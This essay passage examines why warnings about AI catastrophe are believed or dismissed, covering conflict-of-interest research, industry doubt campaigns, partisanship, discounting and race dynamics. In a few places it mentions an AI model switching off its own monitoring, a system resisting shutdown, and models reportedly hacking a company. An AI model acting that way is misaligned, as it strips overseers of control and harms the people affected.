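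Auditors are a closer match for those managers, because they have to judge a company that pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effect is modest, but nobody had any real money or client at stake, and the consent form had told the auditors that the study was about bias.

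Moore and his colleagues then ran an experiment with real payments. In groups of four, 112 participants played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Each agent gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

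Some agents earned more if their client got a better price, while others received a flat $9. The flat-fee agents also showed the bias, so being on someone's side was apparently enough to cause it. Payment by results made no significant difference to the private valuations. The groups and sums were small, so the experiment doesn't show that shares worth millions are harmless. But it does suggest that a safety manager at an AI company could be biased toward the company without owning shares in it, and that a ban on owning them would only partly solve the problem.

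Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Penalties for lying will do little to prevent it, since the people affected don't think they are lying.

### Businesses that ignored early warnings

Experiments can isolate motivated reasoning, but they reveal little about deceit or organised doubt. The main evidence on those is historical. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes on early warnings. In virtually all of them, companies expected to profit by carrying on as before. The volumes mostly collect warnings that proved correct, so they can show how companies ignore correct warnings but not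 how often.

A company that deceives the public says something different from what it knows. Internal documents released through a trial in Minnesota showed that tobacco companies knew about the effects of nicotine and deliberately obscured them from consumers. Exxon publicly denied a climate problem that it had privately identified. Nobody could have established the deceit from the companies' public statements alone, because those would have looked much the same if executives had sincerely doubted the science.

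A company can organise doubt without falsifying results if it pays for the studies and methods most likely to produce a favourable answer. A regulator who counts published papers will then see a divided field. For more than 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for and carried out all the relevant studies on the health effects of lead in petrol. When overwhelming evidence showed that the exposure limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, did not protect workers, the producer Brush Wellman started more research and held a conference on why more was needed.

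Manville, the asbestos company, looks more like a case of motivated reasoning. One of its presidents said its managers were "unwilling or unable to believe in the long-term consequences" of hazards they knew about. The testimony is useful but not impartial, since a president would rather admit to self-deception than to fraud.

After asbestos bankrupted it, Manville changed its behaviour. When it learned in 1986 that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer, it labelled the product as possibly carcinogenic despite its lawyers' reluctance. Almost five years later, the excess of cancers turned out to be too small to justify the label. Le Menestrel and Rode nevertheless report that the company benefited from acting, so even a false alarm need not hurt a business that acts on it.

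Governments can have conflicting interests too. During the outbreak of mad cow disease, the British agriculture ministry had to both promote the food industry's economic interests and protect the public from dangerous food. A government that wants to lead the world in AI and also judge whether AI is safe is in a similar position.

### Doubt about superintelligence as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether people might deliberately sow doubt about superintelligence, as the tobacco industry did about the harms of cigarettes. Baum's *October Newsletter* gives two possible motives, avoiding regulation and protecting research funding. Baum argued only that this could happen, so he did not need to show that anyone had done it. The tactic is also hard for outsiders to detect, because a sceptic trying to understand the question and a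 lobbyist trying to delay a law may both say, correctly, that the evidence is incomplete.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares recent calls for more evidence before regulating AI with what defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used to say, and invites readers to guess which quotations came from which debate. It also notes that technology companies produce much of the research on AI and have close ties to the academics who produce the rest. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but a request for more evidence can be honest, and sometimes the evidence is weak. Internal documents exposed the tobacco companies, and no comparable set of documents about superintelligence has come out of the AI companies.

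There are signs of organised campaigning. *The Closing Window* mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Based on these opening sums for the 2026 midterm elections, the opponents of state laws had about five times as much money.

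Neither sum shows what the donors believe. Someone who sincerely thinks regulation would be disastrous has as much reason to fund a campaign as someone who only wants to protect an investment, and so does someone who thinks AI could kill everyone.

### The charge against the people who warn

Many critics argue that the warnings themselves serve the industry. They make three different claims: that the warnings work as marketing, that they encourage rules that hurt rivals, and that they distract from present harms.

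The law professor Ryan Calo made the first and third of these arguments in Undark, in response to the 2023 statement on extinction. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but called doomsaying "great marketing", because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Businesses would fear being left behind without it, and American officials would fear losing to China. He added that talking about a hypothetical threat cost the companies much less than fixing the errors, bias, surveillance and job losses that AI was already causing.

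Critics who make this charge can point to the companies' conduct. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed for share offerings. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, and was unwilling to do so alone, would have behaved in much the same way, so this conduct cannot show whether the warnings were sincere, though it may deserve criticism in either case.

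The second claim is about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry comes to dominate the agency or legislature meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and operated "primarily for its benefit". In AI, a safety law could favor large developers because a fixed compliance cost would burden small ones more. Suppose that complying costs any developer $10 million a year. That is half the income of a start-up that earns $20 million, but less than 0.1% of the $11.5 billion that Anthropic took in during the second quarter of 2026 alone.

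The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) called the fears of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, convenient for crushing his competition. The investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true but doesn't address the concern about small competitors. Amodei had endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees, so the worry about regulatory capture has some basis. But that worry is about how a rule is designed. Legislators can exempt small companies or choose a different regulator, and neither choice changes the probability of a disaster.

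The fullest version of the distraction charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more evidence of harm. He argues that AI executives play up future threats to make present ones look small and to make it seem that only the technology's makers can control it. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States. He says she then pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

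The sequence suggests that the first event caused the last, but doesn't show it. The AI Act passed in 2024 with duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked. That would be surprising if the distraction had succeeded. Kayser-Bril also doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. Wiener, who had no AI product to sell, was already warning about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, decades before the companies existed.

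These critics accuse the industry of opposite tactics. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* likens calls to wait for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics, while Kayser-Bril sees something worse in the refusal to wait. Different companies could well be using each tactic. But if a critic treats both reassurance and alarm as proof of bad faith, nothing a company says could count as evidence against the accusation.

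### Senator Moreno's letter

On 5 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, sent Amodei a letter asking how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings in it while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Moreno noted that investors were discussing a valuation of almost $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. He cited Jacob Coxon's resignation, an estimate by a safety researcher that there is a more than 10% chance AI kills everyone within a decade, and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He called such commentary "panic-inducing" and wanted Amodei to emphasize national security instead.

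The letter is hard to reconcile with the charge that warnings are marketing. Moreno's question makes sense only if warnings should deter investors, whereas the marketing charge assumes that they attract them. Nothing Moreno is reported to have written addresses whether 25% is too high. He objects to the warning's effect on the public, but a warning can be correct even if it causes panic.

A cold answer to his question is that the shares might do very well if everything goes fine, and Amodei has also said that a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe leaves a 75% to 90% chance of that. The offer is therefore consistent with the warning, but this doesn't settle whether anyone should be allowed to make the bet on behalf of everyone else. A company selling shares in the United States must also disclose serious risks to its business, so keeping quiet might have been worse. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's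 political problem will get worse before it gets better*, concluded from Anthropic's filings that the company was worried about its regulatory future and had reason to be.

Amodei had responded to related criticism in August, when people blamed his talk of concentrated power and lost jobs for a growing backlash against AI. If his warnings are marketing, they seem to have put off many customers. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), he conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and said that the best reply would be "actually curing cancer" and other diseases.

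### What a motive proves

The argument that a warning is false because the speaker gains from it runs roughly as follows.

1. The speaker gains if people believe the warning.
2. Someone who gains from a warning would give it whether or not the danger was real.
3. A warning that someone would give either way is no evidence of danger.
4. Therefore the danger is not real.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the speaker. It is plausible for a chief executive whose rivals would suffer under new rules, but much less so for I. J. Good, who was 82 and retired when he changed his mind. The second is usually too strong, because a motive makes a false warning more likely but not certain. The third is correct. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they show only that the warning provides no evidence, which leaves the probability of the danger unchanged.

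In the earlier example, a source that warned about 80% of real dangers and 10% of harmless cases raised the probability of danger from 1% to 7.5%. If greed led the source to warn about 80% of harmless cases as well, its warning would leave the probability at 1%. A warning would lower the probability only if the source warned about harmless cases more often than real dangers.

People with a stake in a warning are sometimes right. The oyster growers of Arcachon, in France, campaigned for restrictions on TBT, a chemical in boat paint, because they feared it would damage their business, and TBT did harm oysters. It is a mistake to dismiss a warning just because the people giving it stand to gain, and just as bad to conclude that a danger exists because a company profits by denying it. The company's profit is only a reason to give its denial little weight.

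By the same arithmetic, a warning should count for more when it costs the speaker money. Suppose that people who would lose a great deal by speaking warn about only 40% of real dangers and about 1% of harmless ones. Their silence is not very reassuring, because they stay silent about most real dangers. But when one of them speaks, the probability that the danger is real rises from 1% to about 29%. This is why it matters that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Coxon were prepared to give up company equity when they left.

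Such a sacrifice is good evidence against deceit, but it does little to rule out the other mechanisms. People have given up far more than shares for false beliefs. Those who leave an AI company in protest may also find admirers, donors and a new career among people who already agree with them. Selection also affects the institutions that study AI catastrophe. Few people join one if they think the subject is nonsense, and philanthropists who pay for such research tend to fund those who expect to find a danger.

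Where Amodei's warnings fall on this scale depends on whether they cost his company money or make it money, and nobody has measured that. His support for a particular rule would be easier to judge than his general warnings, because anyone can work out whether the rule would cost Anthropic more than its rivals. An official could also ask people whose interests differ. If a company, its competitors, its insurers and its former employees separately reach similar estimates of a danger, no single motive can easily explain their agreement.

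## How prejudice between groups shapes the response

A listener with nothing to gain or lose can still dismiss a warning because of who gave it, or because accepting it would mean disagreeing with their own side. Researchers have described three ways this happens.

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or reject factual claims according to what one's group believes. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to give them less credibility than the evidence warrants. The intergroup sensitivity effect is the tendency to resent criticism of one's group more when it comes from an outsider than from a member.

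Suppose a manager at an AI company rejects a report that the company's latest model is unsafe. If the report seems wrong because everyone the manager respects thinks such fears are silly, the cause is identity-protective cognition, and the manager would probably reject the report even from a friend. If a woman wrote the report and the manager would have believed a man, the cause is testimonial injustice. If the manager resents the criticism because its author has never worked at an AI company, the cause is the intergroup sensitivity effect, and the manager may privately suspect that the report is right.

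### How people decide who is an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 American adults to judge invented scientists. Each scientist had a photograph, a doctorate from a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants read an excerpt from the scientist's book about climate change, nuclear waste or the right to carry concealed handguns. The excerpt called the risk high for some participants and low for others. Participants then said whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert whom a friend should read.

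When the scientist called climate change a serious danger, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values (roughly, those who favour equality and shared responsibility) accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. The pattern reversed when the same man, with the same credentials, played down the danger.

Some of this could be sound reasoning rather than prejudice. Suppose a listener assumes that 90% of scientists with such credentials are competent, that competent ones are right 95% of the time, and that incompetent ones are right half the time. If the listener is already 90% sure that a danger isn't real and a scientist says it is, the listener's estimate of the chance that this scientist is competent should fall to about 72%. But this doesn't explain why people's values predicted their judgements on subjects as unrelated as climate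 and handguns. Loyalty to a group would explain it, since the evidence gives no obvious reason for those opinions to go together.

### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

In 2002, Matthew Hornsey, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues kept the claim the same and changed the speaker, the reverse of what Kahan and his colleagues did. Australians read negative and positive comments about Australia from a person described as either Australian or foreign. Across three experiments, readers tolerated criticism surprisingly well from a fellow Australian and reacted more defensively to the same words from a foreigner.

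In later work, foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there, according to a University of Queensland press release (2004). Readers seemed to care more about whether the critic meant to be constructive than about the critic's expertise. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) also found greater defensiveness toward outsiders' criticism among African American, European American and Latinx students.

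A social rule about who can criticise whom may explain the preference for criticism from insiders better than defensiveness does. British people who read criticism of Australians also preferred it from an Australian, even though their own group wasn't being criticised. *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* argues that most of the classic studies were too small to be reliable, and reports a larger experiment with a plan published in advance. The researchers expected that only committed members of the criticised group would make a personal sacrifice to act against an outside critic, but the effect was larger among bystanders, in both what they said and what they did.

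Engineers who build language models may still be unreceptive to an ethics professor who has spent years learning how the models work. They will probably listen more readily to a colleague, and colleagues did support Jacob Coxon in September 2026. But resigning in order to speak may immediately make an employee look like an outsider. The experiments tested responses to criticism of a group's character, and nobody knows how far the results apply to a claim that a machine is dangerous.

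### Fricker's account of testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the idea of testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One of her main examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered the man she planned to marry. The dead man's father dismisses her suspicion, saying that there is female intuition and then there are facts. Fricker thinks he wrongs Marge, but that a man of the 1950s may have had too little chance to recognise this prejudice to be fairly blamed for it.

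Distrusting an honest person can be an innocent mistake rather than an injustice. Fricker imagines a listener who doubts an honest man because he avoids eye contact and keeps pausing, as a liar might, when he is only shy. A harder example is a panel of journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a research method. Fricker counts their treatment of authors who use it as testimonial injustice, even though the prejudice has nothing to do with race or sex and may not affect the rest of those authors' lives.

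Much early work on AI catastrophe appeared on blogs and internet forums, and an official might ignore anything published there. This could be a sensible way to save time, since forums have no referees. But the official is acting more like Fricker's panel if he or she still ignores the same authors after they publish in journals, or readily quotes blog posts by people on the other side.

### Labels for people concerned with extinction

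Critics often call people who fear extinction from AI "doomers". The word lumps together someone who puts the risk at 6% and someone who puts it at 99%. Using it as a reason to disbelieve them is also circular, because people get the label for their conclusion, whatever their reasoning.

A second label is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its donors have paid for a large share of the research on AI catastrophe, so the label is relevant to questions about funding. The movement's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His fraud raises fair questions about how the movement chose its allies, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can control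 a superhuman machine.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a more developed critique in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that mostly look forward to technology transforming humanity. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements' utopian hopes drive the race to build human-level AI. They place people who expect paradise from AI in the same tradition as people who expect extinction.

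This history may explain why some people wanted to build such machines, but it is a weak reason to doubt the danger, because a prediction with disreputable origins can still be true. The bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to ban it. Gebru and Torres recommend giving up the attempt to build all-purpose systems in favour of AI with a limited, testable purpose, which is closer to the superintelligence ban than either side tends to admit.

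Some critics discount the speakers more directly. A University of Washington press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, refers to "doomsayers" and "spotlight-seeking luminaries". It describes a paper by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues. Jecker points out that technology leaders are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities. She says most people in the industry don't need to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. She also says tech workers lack formal training in ethics and shouldn't lead public debates about it.

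Her point about loans and parole is a good reason to expect gaps in what these people talk about and to invite others into the discussion, but it doesn't make what they do say less likely to be true. Training in ethics matters for deciding which risks a society should accept, but much less for predicting whether a system will resist being switched off.

### The case for putting present harms first

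The two camps also disagree about substance. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the statement on extinction the day it appeared. They accepted that a future AI system might go rogue, but argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously were more likely to do comparable damage, and would do it sooner. They said that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since they hadn't, they presumably thought the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In that case, the three argued, the harms AI was already causing should come first.

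That argument doesn't depend on who signed the statement, and it deserves an answer on its merits. Its weakest premise is that the danger is far off, which was easier to believe in May 2023 than after three more years of rapid progress. Even a distant risk can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Lazar and colleagues added that people from groups poorly represented among the signatories had long warned of large-scale risks from AI "without receiving so much attention".

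Gebru is the best-known example. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Some of the companies improved their products after this warning.

People worried about extinction have sometimes been dismissive in return. In a CNN interview in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Gebru and others who had spoken out at Google were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Taken literally, his remark compares the size of two dangers without questioning anyone's credibility. But he was talking about people who had lost their jobs after raising concerns, and critics heard the remark as a justification for not having supported them.

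### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, she wrote a paper on the dangers of very large language models. It discussed their energy use, the prejudices they pick up from their training text, and their ability to produce fluent language without understanding it. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities.

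Google replied in early December that it was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, wrote that internal reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper only a day before the deadline. He also said the paper had overlooked research on making models more efficient and less biased.

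Gebru said that Google had fired her and that she had not resigned. Members of her team disputed that the company normally enforced the two-week rule. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not concede that Google had been wrong to dismiss her. The paper passed outside review and appeared at a conference in March 2021.

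Gebru is a Black woman who was complaining about how Google treated people like her, so testimonial injustice is a plausible explanation. So is self-interest, because large language models were becoming important to Google's business. Reuters reported in late December 2020, the month she left, that Google had asked other researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on a sensitive subject, which fits self-interest better. A third possibility is that an ordinary quarrel about procedure escalated. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare how Google treated similar papers, submitted equally late, by white men and on less awkward subjects, but no outsider has had the records to do that.

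### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Jecker and other critics, including those who call the warnings marketing, say that attention to extinction distracts from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various dangers.

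Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise argue that talking about jobs and mental health raises concern more effectively than talking about extinction. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they had a practical reason to study this.

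These results are strong evidence against the claim that fear of extinction displaces people's other fears. They provide much less evidence about legislatures and newsrooms, where time spent on one subject is unavailable for others. In the University of Zurich's account of the experiments, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Testing whether attention to extinction displaces other concerns in institutions would require tracking something like committee hearings or research grants over several years.

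### Party and AI risk in the United States

Identity-protective cognition would become a much bigger obstacle if AI risk turned into a partisan issue, as climate change did. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Tech Brew (2025) reported that this gap had closed by 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited.

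Liberals have since become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals now have this worry, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. On a broader question in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

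Liberals have therefore moved towards the warning, while conservatives have not turned against it. Liberals may have been responding to the news about AI, but conservatives lived through the same three years of news. Party loyalty is another possible explanation, because the White House changed hands during that time and the new administration sided with the industry on many questions. Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

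The parties are closer on what the government should do. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast, and that similar shares of both wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which means many voters have no party position on AI to follow yet.

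Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, described a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead. People who agree about the danger can still disagree in this way, because the dispute is mostly about the downsides of slowing down and whether it would work.

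The public doesn't seem to need to trust the messengers to worry about AI, either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% gave both answers. Public disbelief therefore doesn't explain inaction in Washington well, though legislators and executives may have group loyalties that polls of the public don't measure.

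### When a group's agreement counts for less

The best argument for discounting people's warnings because of the group they belong to is that members of a close community don't form their views independently. Many people who warn about extinction have read the same few authors, gone to the same conferences and taken grants from the same foundations.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap matters. Suppose that n people make equally reliable estimates and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as informative as the average of this many independent people:

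n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between people's opinions is 0.1, 100 people count as about 9 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they count as about 2, and so would a million people. Nobody has measured the correlation for people who fear extinction from AI. It is presumably high among those who met through effective altruism, and much lower between them and Norbert Wiener, who died decades before the movement existed. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are in between. They came to the worry late, after long careers building the technology, but by then they had had years to hear the community's arguments.

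The formula never gives a result below 1, however high the correlation. Shared sources can reduce a crowd to a single opinion, but they can't make that opinion worthless or turn it into evidence of safety. The same discount applies to sceptics, and applying it only to doomers has no statistical basis. Engineers at one company share managers, eat lunch together and hold the same stock options, and critics of the "TESCREAL bundle" cite one another.

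The discount also applies only to testimony, meaning claims that a listener accepts on the speaker's word. Suppose 100 effective altruists send an official a letter saying that a new model is dangerous, along with a log of a test in which the model switched off its own monitoring. The official can fairly count the letter as two or three opinions. The discount doesn't apply to the log, because an independent engineer can rerun the test and will get the same result whoever sent it. An audit of error rates can be checked in the same way, even if the official regards the auditor as an activist. An official who dismisses both the letter and the log because doomers sent them is acting on prejudice, even if the log later turns out to be faulty.

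## How short-term thinking shapes the response

People who complain that governments and companies think only of the short term may mean any of three things. Discounting is valuing an outcome less because it comes later. Short tenure is holding an office or a job so briefly that the harm would fall on a successor. Rivalry is the fear that pausing would let a competitor gain. Longer terms of office would address only short tenure. A dictator with no foreign rivals and decades left in power could still discount the future, and a company owner who cared deeply about her great-grandchildren could still refuse to pause because a competitor wouldn't.

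### Discounting

Economists usually express discounting as a yearly rate. At a rate d, a loss L that comes after t years counts today as

L ÷ (1 + d)^t

A loss of 1,000 in ten years counts as about 614 today when discounted at 5% a year, and about 162 at 20%. Suppose a precaution costing 300 today would certainly prevent that loss. Someone who discounts at 5% would pay for it and someone who discounts at 20% would not, even though they agree completely about the danger.

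Some discounting of money is sensible because money can be invested. At 5% a year, 614 set aside today will grow to 1,000 in ten years, enough to pay for 1,000 of damage then. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to deaths. The rule for acting on warnings already includes the probability of the harm, so raising the discount rate because the future is uncertain would count the same doubt twice.

People often discount the future far more steeply than investment returns justify. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), the Harvard researcher Max Bazerman gives the example of a choice between $20,000 today and $24,000 in a year. Many people take the $20,000, though waiting would earn them 20%, a very good return. Bazerman also describes a leading American university that renovated its buildings without using the products that would have been cheapest in the long run, because its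 construction budget counted only upfront costs. Harvard set up a central account to pay for worthwhile projects that its colleges might otherwise reject for this reason.

### What voters reward

Elected officials have a further reason to neglect prevention if it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, while spending on preparedness had no measurable effect.

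Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all, after allowing for 4% interest and for the projects gradually wearing out. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief but only $195 million on preparedness. The estimated savings are averages, and an extra dollar would probably have gone to a less urgent project and prevented less damage. The government also didn't distribute the money at random, so other differences between counties may explain part of the results.

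The evidence suggests that impatience doesn't explain voters' "myopic" choices. By the same formula, a dollar of preparedness would still be worth more than $4 to someone who discounted future benefits at 20% a year, so even a very impatient voter should have wanted it. Voters didn't respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years. They also ignored preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term, so longer terms would probably not have helped much.

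Relief seemed to win votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is for shared needs. Another possible explanation, which Healy and Malhotra raised but did not test, is that voters can't see the damage a flood wall prevented.

Safety work on AI has both of these disadvantages and a third. A president can win votes by responding generously to a hurricane, but after an extinction there would be no voters left to reward the response.

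A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) hoped that Congress would act on AI after a smaller shock, the news that OpenAI's models had hacked a company that summer, without waiting for something worse.

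### Predictable surprises

Bazerman and his colleague Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that surprises an organisation even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Their best-known example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government knew that hijackers had tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower in 1994. In 1995 it learned of a plot to hijack eleven airliners and crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had also described lax screening at American airports. Nobody knew the date or the targets, but Bazerman and Watkins argue that leaders knew enough to fix the screening.

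Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, as it does with other warnings that people recall after a disaster. Because the heads of the leading AI companies have signed a statement about the risk of extinction, an AI catastrophe would fit the definition, but that doesn't make one more likely.

Bazerman also warns against looking for a single cause. He lists steep discounting of the future, excessive optimism, self-serving views about who is to blame, reluctance to do a small harm for a greater good, and unwillingness to invest in preventing a problem one hasn't seen. Organisations and politics add further obstacles. In AI, competition is the obstacle leaders mention most openly.

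### Two companies and a shared danger

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument for racing in a simple payoff table before criticising it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Here the two players are companies, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | B pauses | B continues |
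|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is impatient.

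Now suppose each company believes that a disaster would harm it too. Say each company's expected loss is 2 if one of them continues and 3 if both do. Subtracting these losses gives a different table.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| A continues | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A should now pause if it expects B to pause, and continue if it expects B to continue, so the dilemma has become a problem of trust. If the expected loss when both continue were 5, A would get −3 by continuing alongside B and −2 by pausing, so it should pause whatever B does.

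The decision therefore depends on how much danger each company thinks it adds. Suppose A believes that B will continue and that disaster is just as likely whether or not A joins in. Then A should continue even if the expected loss is 1,000, because continuing gives it −998 and stopping gives it −1,000. Elon Musk reasoned much like this in June 2025, in a remark quoted in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. He said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI, then realised that it was happening with or without him and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

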